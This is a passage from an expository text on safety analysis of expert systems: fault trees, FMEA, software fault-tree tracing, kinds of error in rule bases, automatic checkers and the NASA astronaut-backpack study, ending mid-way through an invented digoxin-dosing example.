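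The effect grows with the number of backups. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider a system that fails only if three identical components all fail, each with a probability of 0.001. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing all three is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. Suppose instead that 1% of failures come from a cause that affects all three components, such as a manufacturing flaw that inspectors missed. The probability of losing all three this way is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher. They warn that a calculated probability of one in a billion or less is fictitious and generally means the analyst has left out more likely causes.

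An analyst can draw a common cause, such as the controller, in the tree only after noticing it. Other causes are harder to anticipate. Stamatelatos and colleagues mention check valves that someone installed backwards and nobody tested afterwards, so the error went undetected. For identical backups, they recommend adding a general basic event, "all of these fail from a common cause", with a probability estimated from past failures. In the simplest model, analysts use a single number, β (beta), for the share of a component's failures that also affect the others. In the three-component example, β is 0.01.

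### Which events matter most

Analysts use importance measures to decide which basic events deserve attention. One measure is how far the probability of the top event T would fall if a basic event X never occurred. Another is how far it would rise if X were certain to occur, which is Pr(T given X) − Pr(T). The table shows the figures behind both measures for the pump, where the starting probability of the top event is 0.00002.

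| Basic event | Its probability | Top event if it never occurs | Top event if it is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump fault (P) | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| Alarm fault (A) | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Controller fault (C) | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 1 |

By the first measure, the three events are equally important, since eliminating any one of them would halve the risk. By the second, they clearly differ. If the alarm broke and nobody noticed, about one treatment in a thousand would end in an unannounced overdose, whereas every treatment would end in one if a software update made the controller always underestimate the flow. The hospital should therefore guard most carefully against anything that could make the controller worse, even though its fault is the rarest of the three.

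Larger trees usually have a clearer ranking of basic events. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that often only 10% to 20% of these events contribute significantly to the probability of the top event, so engineers can spend less on the rest.

### Working forwards with FMEA

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which Leveson considers unsuitable for safety work, goes in the opposite direction, from the failure modes of each part to their effects on the whole system. Stamatelatos and colleagues use the example of two amplifiers that back each other up, each with a failure probability of 0.001. They assume that 90% of failures leave an amplifier "open", which does no harm as long as the other one works. Another 5% are short circuits, which disable the whole system. To be cautious, they assume that the remaining 5% do too. Each amplifier therefore has a 0.0001 probability of disabling the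 system, which makes 0.0002 for the pair. If they had assumed that every amplifier failure would disable the system, the result would have been 0.002, ten times as much.

An FMEA of the infusion pump would identify the controller fault as dangerous. It would also record that a pump fault sets off the alarm, and that an alarm fault has no immediate effect while the pump is working. Both entries are correct, but they miss the combination {P, A}, which accounts for half the risk. Standard FMEA considers one failure at a time, so a fault tree is most useful for combinations like this one.

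An FMEA covers more than a fault tree does. An analyst going through the pump's failure modes would reach "delivers too little", which could also kill a patient but has no place in a tree about overdoses. Stamatelatos and colleagues therefore recommend working in both directions, with an FMEA as a check on the fault tree. They warn against building a fault tree by joining several FMEAs, because an FMEA does not record how causes combine. They also warn that any of these forward methods is futile if the team is only filling in forms.

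Many FMEA teams rank failure modes by a risk priority number. They usually score each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs, and for how hard it is to detect before it does harm. They multiply the three scores to get a number from 1 to 1,000 and deal with the highest numbers first. The controller fault might score 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 10 for detection, which gives 100. A slight under-delivery that happens fairly often might score 4, 5 and 5, which also gives 100. The two get the same priority although only the controller fault is likely to kill anyone, so teams often set a separate rule for the highest severity scores. The number is only a ranking aid, not a probability, and a score of 200 does not mean twice the risk of a score of 100.

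### Tracing backwards through a program

Leveson and her colleagues adapted fault trees to software by treating program statements as the steps between cause and effect. The analyst assumes that the program has just produced a dangerous output and asks what must have been true immediately before. NASA explains in its guidance on the technique that the starting point has to be specific, because "system fails" is too vague to analyze usefully.

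The following short program for the infusion pump is similar to NASA's example. It raises the rate in steps of 10 millilitres per hour, then sends the result to the pump if the patient's line is connected. The number of steps is always zero or more.

```
while steps > 0 do
    steps := steps - 1
    rate := rate + 10
if line_connected then
    send rate to pump
```

Suppose any rate above 100 is dangerous. The analyst starts at the last line and works upwards, using a standard piece of fault tree, or template, for each kind of statement:

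1. **Branch.** A branch template asks which route could have led to the output. Here the program sends a rate only when the line is connected, so two things must both have been true just before the branch: the line was connected, and the rate was already above 100.
2. **Loop.** A loop template has an OR gate, because the program may have skipped the loop or gone through it at least once. If it skipped the loop, the rate was above 100 from the start.
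3. **Assignment.** If the program did go through the loop, the analyst works out what each assignment changed. The rate can be above 100 after the program adds 10 only if it was above 90 before. Going back through every pass, the starting rate plus 10 times the number of steps must have been above 100.
4. **Input.** The analyst has now reached the values that a nurse entered. A starting rate of 60 with five steps produces 110, so the dangerous output is possible.

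The result is the weakest precondition, the least that must be true beforehand for the dangerous output to follow. Here, the condition is that the line is connected and the starting rate plus 10 times the number of steps is more than 100. If the condition can never be true, the program cannot produce that output. If it is always true, the program is unsafe whatever anyone enters. If it is only sometimes true, as here, the programmer can add a check before the loop that rejects entries that meet it. This loop is easy to analyse because each pass adds the same amount, but loops in real programs can be much harder to summarise.

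A tester works forwards and might try a starting rate of 20 with five steps, get 70 and find nothing wrong. The backward analysis covers every combination of entries at once, but only for the one output the analyst asked about. Rushby adds that analysts can join software fault trees to hardware trees because both use the same symbols. The event "the controller underestimates the flow" in the pump's tree could become the top of a tree for the controller's program. Joining the trees matters because a software error may cause an accident only when a person or a piece of hardware fails at the same time.

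### Results on real programs

Rushby recounts an early trial in which Leveson and Harvey analysed the flight and telemetry program of a spacecraft, which NASA identifies as FIREWHEEL. In two days, they analysed over 1,250 lines of assembly code and found a sequence of events that could have destroyed the spacecraft. An independent group had already tested the program and missed it. NASA adds that the cause was an unanticipated hazard in the spacecraft's environment.

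The trial is good evidence that working backwards can find dangerous errors that testing misses, and with little effort. But it covered only one small program, and Leveson had helped develop the method. It also had no comparison group, so another two days of testing by someone new to the program might have found the same problem.

Analysts later applied the method to the software that shuts down a Canadian nuclear power plant, about 6,000 lines of Pascal and Fortran. According to NASA, this took three person-months, compared with 30 person-years for full verification of the same software. The analysts found no errors, but they used the trees to decide where to add checks that the plant was in a safe condition. NASA cautions that larger programs would probably take proportionally more effort.

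Automated tools can help build and prune fault trees. In *Software Fault Tree Analysis of an Automated Control System Device*, Winter (1995) analysed 74,000 lines of control software for a missile test facility at China Lake in California. One tool turned the program's statements into templates, and others let him display the trees and prune irrelevant branches. The work took less than 100 hours, or about 740 lines per hour. The speed is encouraging, but the analysis is useful only if the pruning keeps the dangerous branches.

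### The specification behind the tree

Software fault-tree analysis depends less on the specification than ordinary verification does. An analyst who starts from a dangerous output can find that a program is unsafe even though it meets all its requirements. But someone still has to define which outputs are dangerous, in terms the program uses. In the pump example, the dangerous output was defined as "a rate above 100". If the safe limit for a baby is 20, the pump could still give a baby a fatal overdose at a rate of 50, even if the analyst traced every line correctly and the programmer added a check for rates above 100.

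At this point, analysts rely on the specification being right, which Winter acknowledges is an assumption. NASA says that developers still need other methods to establish that the requirements are correct and complete. It gives the example of American air traffic control software that had been very reliable until controllers tried to use it in Britain. The program could not handle both east and west longitudes, so it folded the map of Britain in half at the Greenwich meridian.

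The same assumption would hide the missing age rule in MYCIN. Suppose an analyst started from "the program recommends tetracycline for a six-year-old" and traced the inference engine's code backwards. The analyst would find that every statement did what its programmer intended. The trace would end where the engine reads in its rules, because the rules are input to the engine, just as the nurse's numbers are input to the pump. To go further, the analyst would have to put the rules into the tree as possible causes.

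## How knowledge goes wrong, and which errors can be detected

Analysts need to know how a rule base can be wrong before they can put rules into a fault tree as causes. A rule base can lead the inference engine to a false conclusion or lack something the engine needs to reach a true one.

### Incorrect and incomplete rule bases

Let R be the rule base, c the accurate facts of one case, and p a conclusion. The notation R, c ⊢ p means that the engine derives p from R and c, and R, c ⊬ p means that it does not.

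- R is incorrect if, for some case c, R, c ⊢ p although p is false of that patient.
- R is incomplete for a task if, for some case c, p is true of that patient and the task needs it, but R, c ⊬ p.

The second definition mentions the task because every rule base leaves out almost everything, and only gaps that affect the task make it incomplete. For example, a system that advises on antibiotics doesn't need rules about broken legs.

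Logicians apply the terms "sound" and "complete" to reasoning. Lucas (1995), in *Logic engineering in medicine*, explains that when deduction is both, every conclusion follows from the stored knowledge and no relevant conclusion is missing. The stored knowledge can still be medically wrong. If the rule base contains a rule that penicillin cures influenza, a sound engine will recommend penicillin for influenza.

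Both definitions also depend on someone being able to establish what is true of the patient. Lydiard (1992), in *Overview of current practice and research initiatives for the verification and validation*, points out that experts make mistakes and disagree about particular cases, and suggests aiming for adequate rather than perfect knowledge. Some facts, however, such as the effect of tetracycline on a child's teeth, do not depend on expert opinion.

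One omission can make a rule base both incomplete and incorrect. Without the age rule, the engine cannot derive that tetracycline is unsuitable for a six-year-old, so it treats the drug as suitable. This is related to the closed-world assumption, under which a program treats whatever it cannot derive as false. In Rushby's example, a program that cannot deduce that alligators are vegetarians assumes that they are not.

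According to Lucas, many medical programs use a weaker version. If a physician enters chest pain and nausea as the patient's complaints, the program assumes that the patient has no fever. If the physician enters no complaints, it assumes nothing. Lucas notes that little is known about when this assumption is medically acceptable. A physician who forgot to ask about fever would leave the same record as one who asked and found none.

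### Nine kinds of knowledge error

The examples below are hypothetical rules for an antibiotic adviser. The correct age limit for tetracycline is the one in MYCIN, 8 years.

| Error | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False conclusion | If the patient has influenza, prescribe penicillin. | Penicillin does not act on viruses. |
| Condition too broad or too narrow | If the patient is under 2, don't prescribe tetracycline. | The condition is too narrow to protect a six-year-old. "Under 18" would be too broad. |
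| Missing rule | (Absent) If the organism is bacteroides, consider clindamycin. | The program never proposes a suitable drug. |
| Missing exception | If penicillin kills the organism, prescribe penicillin. | The rule should exclude patients with an allergy. |
| Conflicting rules | If the patient has meningitis, give the high dose. If the patient has kidney failure, give the low dose. | Some patients have both. |
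| Circular rules | If the patient has an infection, the fever is infectious. If the fever is infectious, the patient has an infection. | Each conclusion depends on the other. |
| Outdated fact | Penicillin kills *Staphylococcus aureus*. | Most strains have become resistant. |
| Wrong certainty weight | If the organism is bacteroides, consider tetracycline (0.82). | Someone swapped the digits of 0.28. |
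| Rule used outside its scope | If the infection is severe, give 500 mg. | The expert meant adults, and the patient is a baby. |

When a rule's condition is too broad, the rule may withhold a useful drug if it is a prohibition, or give a drug to patients who should not have it if it is a recommendation. A missing exception is one way for a condition to be too broad, but it has its own row because the rest of the rule is right and a reviewer may well approve the rule.

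Small errors in the weights may matter less than other kinds of error. Rushby reports that MYCIN's developers varied the weights and found that the exact values made little difference. But a small error can still matter for an individual patient. In the hypothetical consultation with the six-year-old, the only drugs left were tetracycline at 0.28 and carbenicillin at 0.27, so lowering tetracycline's weight by 0.02 would have changed the advice.

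### From the expert to the rule base

The age rule could go wrong at several stages. The expert might believe the limit is 5. Or the expert might know the right limit but never mention it, because all the patients in their clinic are adults. An engineer could type "more than 8" instead of "less than 8". Years later, the hospital might add another drug from the tetracycline family without anyone extending the rule to it.

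If the expert is wrong, good programming won't help. Lydiard suggests consulting several experts in the same field, because a second opinion can reveal weaknesses in the first. This works less well if the experts all learned the same outdated fact from the same textbook.

The next stage is elicitation, in which an engineer interviews the expert or watches the expert work. Lydiard explains that the task may involve judgements that experts have never recognised as judgements. Engineers often cannot reliably establish which information is relevant. They can ask the expert to review their notes, but the expert will notice a wrong statement more easily than a missing one.

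When engineers turn the notes into rules, they often have no specification to check them against. French, Culbert and Hamilton, in *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, surveyed projects at NASA, other government agencies and companies, and found that fewer than half had documented requirements of any kind. They also worked with a group of NASA flight controllers in which one person was usually the expert, developer and user of a program. This arrangement avoids misunderstandings between expert and engineer, but it leaves nobody else to notice a mistake. The group also considered inspections too expensive.

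Maintenance introduces further errors. The software engineer David Parnas, whom Rushby quotes, complained that developers add a new rule whenever they find a case the old rules don't handle, which makes the program hard to understand or predict. Lydiard adds that developers who work this way may not record their assumptions. An engineer who inherits the rule base may then be unable to tell whether a condition such as "less than 8" was a considered limit or a guess.

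### Errors caused by the order of the rules

Rules that are each reasonable can still produce a wrong result if the engine applies them in the wrong order. Suppose the adviser has these two:

1. If tetracycline kills the organism and nothing has excluded the drug, recommend it.
2. If the patient is under 8, exclude tetracycline.

At the start of a six-year-old's consultation, the conditions of both rules hold. If rule 2 fires first, it excludes the drug and rule 1 no longer applies. If rule 1 fires first, the system recommends the drug before excluding it.

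A rule engine chooses among applicable rules using a conflict resolution strategy. Rushby and Crow (1990), in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, studied the strategy in CLIPS, a rule language from NASA's Johnson Space Center. Programmers can give a CLIPS rule a numerical priority, called its salience, and rules with higher salience generally fire first. The engine also prefers rules that newer facts have made applicable, and it does not fire the same rule again until its conditions have changed. But if one fact activates two rules of equal salience, the CLIPS documentation does not guarantee which will fire first.

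A rule base is confluent if it gives the same final result whatever the order. Rushby and Crow tried to adapt a standard mathematical test for confluence, but found that it could give the wrong answer. One of their counterexamples has four rules:

1. Replace A with B.
2. Replace A with C.
3. Replace B with D.
4. Replace C with D, unless E is present.

If the program starts with A alone, it ends with D whichever rule runs first. If it starts with A and E, rule 1 leads to D and E, but rule 2 leads to C and E, where the program stops. The standard test checks only rules whose conditions overlap. Rules 1 and 2 overlap, and both appear to lead to D, so the rule base passes. The test leaves out E because neither of those two rules mentions it.

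Rushby proposed testing the engine in a mode that explores every path instead of stopping at the first. Rushby and Crow later recommended a simpler mode for CLIPS, in which the engine puts rules of equal salience in random order. If the same patient then gets two different recommendations, the developers know that the order matters and can decide whether both are acceptable.

### How automatic checkers work

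Some errors leave traces in the rule base that a program can find. One of the earliest checkers examined the rules of ONCOCIN, a program that advised on chemotherapy. It grouped the rules by the attribute they set, such as a dose, and made a table of every combination of their conditions. The same method works on four hypothetical rules about the dose of an antibiotic:

1. If the patient has meningitis, give the high dose.
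2. If the patient has kidney failure, give the low dose.
3. If the patient is an adult with neither condition, give the standard dose.
4. If the patient is an adult with meningitis, give the high dose.

Three conditions with two possible values each make eight combinations:

| Meningitis | Kidney failure | Age | Rules that apply | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Adult | 1, 2, 4 | High and low |
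| Yes | Yes | Child | 1, 2 | High and low |
| Yes | No | Adult | 1, 4 | High |
| Yes | No | Child | 1 | High |
| No | Yes | Adult | 2 | Low |
| No | Yes | Child | 2 | Low |
| No | No | Adult | 3 | Standard |
| No | No | Child | None | None |

The first two rows conflict. To detect this, the checker needs the information that a patient can have several complaints at once but only one dose at a time. The last row is a gap, because no rule gives a dose for a child with neither condition. Rule 4 is redundant, because rule 1 already covers every patient it applies to. The redundancy is harmless for now, but if someone changed the dose in rule 1 but not in rule 4, adults with meningitis would get two different doses.

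*Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) calls findings like these anomalies, meaning potential errors that a person has to assess. The gap would be intentional if the hospital treated only adults. The ONCOCIN checker assumed that every combination needed a rule, so it could also report gaps for combinations that never occur.

A checker can find circular rules by drawing an arrow from rule A to rule B whenever A's conclusion helps satisfy B's conditions. If a path of arrows leads back to the rule where it started, the rules on that path are circular.

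A full table for twenty yes-or-no conditions would need more than a million rows, so many checkers compare rules in pairs instead. CHECK, a program for Lockheed's expert-system shell, reported a conflict when two rules had the same condition and contradictory conclusions. By that definition, rules 1 and 2 above do not conflict, because their conditions, meningitis and kidney failure, are different.

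Comparing pairs also misses contradictions that take several steps to emerge, which Lydiard expected to be much more common and more troublesome. These four rules follow a pattern that Rushby gives:

1. If the patient has meningitis or sepsis, the infection is severe.
2. If the patient has sepsis or kidney failure, the kidneys are at risk.
3. If the infection is severe, give gentamicin.
4. If the kidneys are at risk, don't give gentamicin.

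A patient with sepsis triggers all four rules, and the program concludes both that it should give gentamicin and that it should not. Rushby describes a better method by Bellman and Walter, which traces each conclusion back to the original inputs. The program gives gentamicin if the patient has meningitis or sepsis, and withholds it if the patient has sepsis or kidney failure. The checker then tests whether the same patient can meet both conditions. A patient with sepsis does, so the rule base is inconsistent.

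The same approach can find gaps between numeric ranges. In an example that Rushby takes from Bellman and Walter, a variable should be "high", "medium" or "false", depending on a whole number and one yes-or-no condition. When the condition is false, the rules give "high" for numbers above 20, "medium" for 7 to 20 and "false" for numbers below 6, so no rule covers 6. Rushby gave the rules to an automatic theorem prover, which could not prove that they covered every case. After he changed "below 6" to "6 or below", the prover succeeded in a couple of seconds.

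Checkers find problems in real rule bases. Rushby describes Pearce's work on two programs that diagnosed faults in a satellite's electrical power system. Engineers wrote the first program's 110 rules by hand. A checker found seven problems in them, and the program correctly diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated failures. A computer generated the second program's 75 rules from a model of the power system, and development took half as long. The checker found no problems in these rules, and the program correctly diagnosed all 14 failures.

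Fourteen failures and one pair of programs are not much evidence that generated rules are generally better. Generating rules from a model does let engineers review the model, which is easier to understand than the rules. But a mistake in the model could produce wrong rules with no anomalies. Rushby also concluded from the success of checkers that many deeper problems probably remain, since even such crude tools find some.

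### Errors that no internal check can find

Suppose a rule base R correctly states that penicillin kills a certain bacterium, and the bacterium later becomes resistant. R is now incorrect, although nobody has edited it. A checker that reads only R will produce the same report before and after the bacterium becomes resistant, so it cannot distinguish a correct rule base from an incorrect one. The correctness of R also depends on facts about patients and bacteria, which the checker does not read.

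The argument also applies to rules that were never true. If a rule gives the age limit for tetracycline as 2 instead of 8, it has the same form as the correct rule, conflicts with no other rule and leaves no gap. The checker could detect the error only by consulting an accurate source outside the rule base, such as a drug reference.

A factor that nobody included is just as hard to find. Suppose the correct dose also depends on whether the patient is pregnant. The table above has no column for pregnancy, so once the developers have resolved the conflict and filled the gap, the checker will report no problems. Adding the column would not reveal the omission either. The table would grow to 16 rows, but the existing rules don't mention pregnancy, so they would apply whether or not the patient is pregnant, and every row would still have a dose. O'Keefe and O'Leary therefore warn that completeness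 checks cannot establish that a system's knowledge is complete.

TEIRESIAS, a program that helped physicians extend MYCIN, could detect some omitted conditions. It compared each new rule with patterns in the existing ones. If similar rules all mentioned the patient's age and the new one did not, it asked the physician whether to add a condition about age. That question could have prompted someone writing a rule for tetracycline to think about children. But the program worked only for factors that other rules already mentioned, and the physician still had to know the answer.

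### Errors in a program for astronauts

Rushby and Crow studied a program in which several of these errors occurred together. NASA's Manned Maneuvering Unit was a backpack with 24 nitrogen thrusters that let an astronaut fly outside a spacecraft. It had two sides, A and B, each with its own control electronics and propellant. If the electronics on one side failed, the astronaut had to find the fault and switch by hand to a backup mode in which one side controlled all the working thrusters.

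Engineers at McDonnell Douglas had written a prototype in CLIPS to automate this, using a simplified model of the backpack. The prototype had 104 rules, 73 of which stored the correct thruster settings for each command. If the actual settings differed from these, the program marked that side as suspect, tested both sides in backup mode and chose one that passed.

Rushby and Crow point out that the program followed a fixed procedure and was hardly AI. They reproduced most of it in about 100 lines of BASIC, compared with nearly 1,500 lines of CLIPS. It was also a demonstration that nobody had tested exhaustively, so the study does not show how common such errors are in finished systems. It is useful because the researchers examined the program in several ways and recorded what they found:

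1. They wrote down what the program ought to do. For example, faults of a given class must not go undetected, and the process of recovery must never make the backpack unsafe.
2. They described mathematically how CLIPS selects and applies rules, and tried to verify that the program carried out its steps in the right order.
3. They searched the rules for anomalies, using a CLIPS checking tool, a text editor and their own reading.
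4. They divided the possible inputs into 11 classes that the program should treat alike, and ran thousands of tests.

The search for anomalies found mostly small mistakes. One rule recorded the fact "checking thruster" instead of "checking thrusters". Two rules had the same name, and the program recorded four facts that it never used. Four gyroscope rules required the automatic attitude control to be off, although all the others required it to be on.

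The program failed the tests in four of the 11 classes. It went into an endless loop when the astronaut gave no command. In two classes, it reported that both sides had a related failure before it finished testing them, but then recovered correctly. The fourth failure, which occurred when there were several commands at once, was more dangerous.

The developers had assumed that the astronaut would give only one command at a time, but the program never checked this. Each fault-detection rule applied only when no other command was present. If the astronaut turned and moved sideways at the same time, no rule applied, so the program reported no fault. In one test with two commands, side A fired only one of the two thrusters it should have fired, and the program still reported no failure. The real backpack accepted combined commands, so the program could miss faults during ordinary flight. Rushby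 and Crow concluded that a program should check its basic assumptions and never appear to work normally when they don't hold.

The verification attempt failed because the program depended on the order of its rules. Once side A was suspect, a rule that would detect a fault in its backup mode and a rule that would declare the side good could both apply. The program worked only because the fault-detection rules came earlier in the file and that version of CLIPS happened to choose them first. When Rushby and Crow moved the recovery rules ahead of the test rules, a faulty side A was "suspected, never tested and declared ok". A different version of CLIPS could have had the same effect with the rules unchanged.

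The program also assumed that only one component could fail at a time, so all but one of its rules for checking fuel use ran only if no failure had been recorded yet. If the control electronics failed and a tank leaked at the same time, the program could report the electronics failure and never check for the leak. Rushby and Crow list the exception as an error because it departs from the assumption, although it was the only fuel rule that could still have detected a second failure. The assumption had some basis, since NASA designed the backpack to keep working after one failure. After a second, the astronaut would have to call for rescue, but an astronaut who did not know about the leak might call too late.

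Another assumption was that a side's primary and backup modes failed independently. When side A failed in primary mode, the program tested A's backup mode first. Rushby and Crow concluded from the backpack's technical documentation that a side which failed in primary mode would almost certainly fail in backup mode too. Testing A's backup mode could fire the wrong thrusters with the astronaut attached. They recommended switching to side B's backup mode first and trying side A again only if B also failed. The original procedure contained no contradiction or gap that a checker could have reported. Rushby and Crow found the problem by comparing the program with a description of the real backpack.

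## Placing knowledge errors in the fault tree

A wrong or missing rule can be a cause in a fault tree, just as a faulty controller can. The analyst starts from a hazardous recommendation and traces back through the rules to find how the program could have reached it. This is harder than tracing a hardware fault because a wrong rule does no harm until it affects a patient's case, and a missing rule leaves nothing in the program to trace.

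### Origins of the proposal

Rushby came close to this idea in 1988. He described software fault trees as a method for conventional programs, but his chapters on testing AI software did not apply them to rules. He did conclude that evaluators have to examine a system's knowledge as well as its code. He pointed out that a developer could write a knowledge-based system in BASIC, but that evaluating it simply as a BASIC program would miss the point. He also expected that developers who wrote precise minimum competency requirements could then use established methods of designing for safety.

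In *Expert systems for safety-critical applications*, Fox, Hammond and colleagues (1994) used the term "consequential safety" for the problem that a system's advice can be unsafe even when its knowledge base has no demonstrable errors and the programs that apply it work as intended. This can happen because knowledge is always incomplete and often uncertain, and people may not understand the limits within which it holds. Fox and colleagues thought this was inevitable in any field that nobody fully understands. They proposed identifying general safety rules that a program could apply explicitly while making a decision, like the four that the OaSiS team wrote for cancer treatment.

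Fox and Subrata Das later published *Safe and Sound* (2000). In *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*, Fox (2001) described the book as combining ideas from knowledge-based systems and software engineering with methods from logic programming and AI planning. Fox and Thomson list explicit hazard management as a separate approach to the safety of medical advisers. *Knowledge Based and Expert Systems* recommends preliminary hazard analysis and FMEA for expert systems, and warns that people will inevitably sue over defects as the systems spread.

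This work extends hazard analysis to knowledge, but drawing a fault tree through individual rules is a further step. We know of no published fault tree of a complete rule base. In 1997, Robertson still thought that knowledge engineers needed a better understanding of how to fit their methods into safety engineering. Analysts can build such a tree by combining Leveson's backward tracing with the kinds of knowledge error found in rule bases, but they have no standard example to follow.

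### Tracing a recommendation back through the rules

Consider an invented program that recommends doses of digoxin, a heart drug. The body removes digoxin mainly through the kidneys, and too much of it can cause a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. The program has two rules:

1. If the patient's kidney clearance is below 30, recommend the low dose.
2. If the patient needs digoxin and nothing calls for the low dose, recommend the standard dose.

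Kidney clearance is roughly how many millilitres of blood the kidneys clean each minute. To keep the example simple, we assume that the standard dose is toxic for any patient who needs the low dose.

The hazard is that the program recommends a toxic dose, but the word "toxic" appears in neither rule. Wong (1998), in *Safety Verification Conditions for Software-Intensive Critical Systems*, calls this distance between the definition of a hazard and the software a "semantic gap". Analysts can bridge it by restating the hazard in the program's terms, as recommending the standard dose for a patient who needs the low dose. They have to use a source other than the program's rules to determine whether a patient needs the low dose, because that is a medical question.

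They then ask how the program could have reached the recommendation. There are five possibilities:

1. A rule fired wrongly, because its condition is too broad or its conclusion is false.
2. A rule that should have blocked the recommendation was absent, or it was present but did not fire.
3. An input was false. A nurse may have typed 80 instead of 20, or the clearance result may be a month old. Wong analyses corrupt and stale temperature readings separately in the example of a chemical factory.
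4. The engine chose the wrong rule, for example by firing rule 2 before rule 1.
5. The code or the hardware failed.

The analyst repeats these questions for each condition of each rule. Suppose a rule draws a conclusion from two conditions, A and B, and the conclusion is wrong for this patient although the engine worked correctly. At least one of these must be true:

- A is false of the patient, although the engine accepted it.
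- B is false of the patient, although the engine accepted it.
- A and B are both true, and the rule itself is wrong.

These three go under an OR gate. They cover every case, because a correct rule with true conditions cannot give a wrong conclusion. If another rule supplied A, the analyst asks the same questions about that rule. If A came from outside the program, the branch ends at the person, instrument or database that supplied it.

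The most important condition in rule 2 is "nothing calls for the low dose". The engine treats it as true whenever no other rule has called for the low dose, even if there is a good medical reason for one. The analyst therefore draws a separate branch for each medical reason. Some patients have two reasons for the low dose, and the program recommends the standard dose only if it misses both, so this case requires an AND gate.

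Some conditions depend on facts that nobody can supply. The program that Rushby and Crow examined for NASA's astronaut backpack assumed that the backpack's two sides shared information about their status, but in the real backpack they apparently did not. Rushby and Crow also disputed the common claim that people can understand a rule base without knowing how its engine works. An analyst who ignored the engine would miss the fourth possibility.

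### Two published examples of tracing

Rushby gives an example of checking rules one at a time against a hazard. A program packs groceries into bags, and a bag may break if it holds 30 pounds or more. A bag counts as full when it holds 6 large items, 12 medium ones or 24 small ones. The heaviest large item weighs 4 pounds, and the heaviest medium and small items weigh 2 pounds each.

Under the rule for large items, a bag can hold at most 6 × 4 = 24 pounds, and under the rule for medium items, at most 12 × 2 = 24 pounds. The rule for small items is unsafe, because 15 of the heaviest ones weigh 30 pounds and the bag is not yet full. Showing by testing that no order can break a bag would be hard, because with six products and up to 100 items per order, there are nearly 10⁷⁸ possible orders.

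Rushby worked forwards from a bag that was still safe, but he identified which rule can cause the hazard, as a fault tree should. His result depends on facts outside the rules. If the shop began to sell a large item that weighed 5 pounds, six of them would weigh 30 pounds, and the rule for large items would become unsafe without anyone editing it.

Real programs are too large to trace by hand. In *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis*, Jahanian, Parker and colleagues used a tool that automatically works backwards through industrial safety programs. They tried it on a power-plant program with more than 2,170 function blocks, standard units such as "take the average of two readings". For each block, the tool identifies which wrong inputs could produce a given wrong output. If an average is too high, for example, at least one of the two readings must be too high. The tool then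 combines these results until only sensor readings are left.

One function of the program shuts off the gas to a boiler when at least two of three sensors report a dangerously low water level. Water density changes with pressure, so the program corrects all three readings using a pressure sensor. The tool found that if this sensor reads too high, the program can miss low water even when all the level sensors are working. The pressure sensor is a common cause, like the controller in the infusion pump.

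But Jahanian and colleagues assume that the program itself is correct, so the tool lists only false inputs. If an engineer had set the low-water threshold at the wrong level, the gas could stay on even though every sensor was accurate, and the tool would not report the threshold as a cause. An analyst who wants knowledge errors in the tree has to drop this assumption and check each threshold and rule as well.

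### The standing defect and the triggering case

A hardware fault usually begins at a particular moment, as when a memory chip burns out. A knowledge error may have existed since someone wrote the faulty rule, and it can stay harmless for years. The analyst therefore represents it with an AND gate whose two inputs are the existing defect and a case that triggers it.

Suppose the correct threshold in rule 1 is 50, and someone typed 30. The standing defect is the wrong number, and the triggering case is a patient with a clearance of 40. The error doesn't affect a patient with a clearance of 20, who gets the low dose anyway, or one with a clearance of 80, who should have the standard dose. It also wouldn't affect the patient with a clearance of 40 if another rule called for the low dose.

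The tree needs both the defect and the triggering case as inputs. The wrong number is always there, so a tree with only the defect would imply that every recommendation was toxic. If the analyst included only the triggering case, the tree would give a patient's kidney disease as the cause and wouldn't show which rule to repair.

The same structure applies outside medicine. *Validating Underlying Knowledge* points out that flat geometry is adequate for everyday life but false for long-distance navigation. A program that measures distances with it has a defect that only a long voyage would trigger. Rushby repeats a claim that British ships' radar in the Falklands War failed to classify incoming Exocet missiles as hostile because their radar signature identified them as French, and France was an ally. If the claim is true, the defect was the assumption that an Exocet must be friendly, and the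 trigger was an Exocet fired by Argentina.

If D is the defect and K is a triggering case, the probability that both are present is:

Pr(D and K) = Pr(D) × Pr(K given D)

Once someone has found the defect, Pr(D) is 1, and the result is the share of cases that trigger it. Estimating Pr(D) for an undiscovered defect is a separate, harder problem.

The share of triggering cases depends on where people use the program. The wrong threshold would do more damage on a ward for elderly patients, many of whom have weak kidneys, than on a ward for young adults. Triggering cases can also cluster. A rate of 1 in 1,000 recommendations could mean that many patients each get one toxic recommendation, or that a few patients get the same one every day. Daily repetition is more dangerous because digoxin can build up in the body.

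### Finding a rule that is not there

Some patients who take digoxin also take amiodarone, another heart drug, which raises the level of digoxin in the blood. Suppose these patients need the low dose, but the program has no rule about amiodarone. An analyst who traces the standard dose back through the program will see nothing wrong, because rule 2 fired for a patient who did need digoxin, and rule 1 correctly did not fire because the patient's kidneys are healthy.

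The rule base doesn't show what else should have called for the low dose, and automatic checkers look for gaps only among the factors that the rules already mention. The analyst therefore needs a list of every medical reason for a low dose, taken from drug references, pharmacists and reports of past incidents, to check whether a rule covers each one. The analyst adds each missing rule to the tree as a standing defect, with its own triggering case. The event needs a specific label, such as "no rule lowers the dose for patients on amiodarone", because "the knowledge is incomplete" is true of every rule base.

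Comparing the list with the rules also reveals wrong rules, such as a threshold of 30 where the drug reference gives 50.

A causal model can help analysts find reasons that are missing from their list. Rushby recommended that developers stop using rule bases without such models, at least for critical applications. In a very simple model for digoxin, the level in the blood depends on how much the patient takes and how quickly the body removes it. Asking what could slow removal points the analyst to kidney disease and also to other drugs, including amiodarone. But the model can be incomplete too. An analyst who assumed that only the condition of the kidneys affects removal might never think of other drugs.

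The sources have to be independent of the program. If the engineers wrote the rules from a guideline that omits amiodarone, an analyst who checks the rules against that guideline will find nothing missing.

### The complete tree for the dose adviser

*Computerised Advice on Drug Dosage Decisions in Childhood Leukaemia* (Hurt, Fox and colleagues, 2003) describes a real program that advises on drug doses, together with a safety strategy. The digoxin adviser and all the figures below are invented.

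The adviser has both of the knowledge errors described above. A pharmacist checks every recommendation before the patient gets the drug, and the top event is "a patient receives a toxic dose of digoxin":

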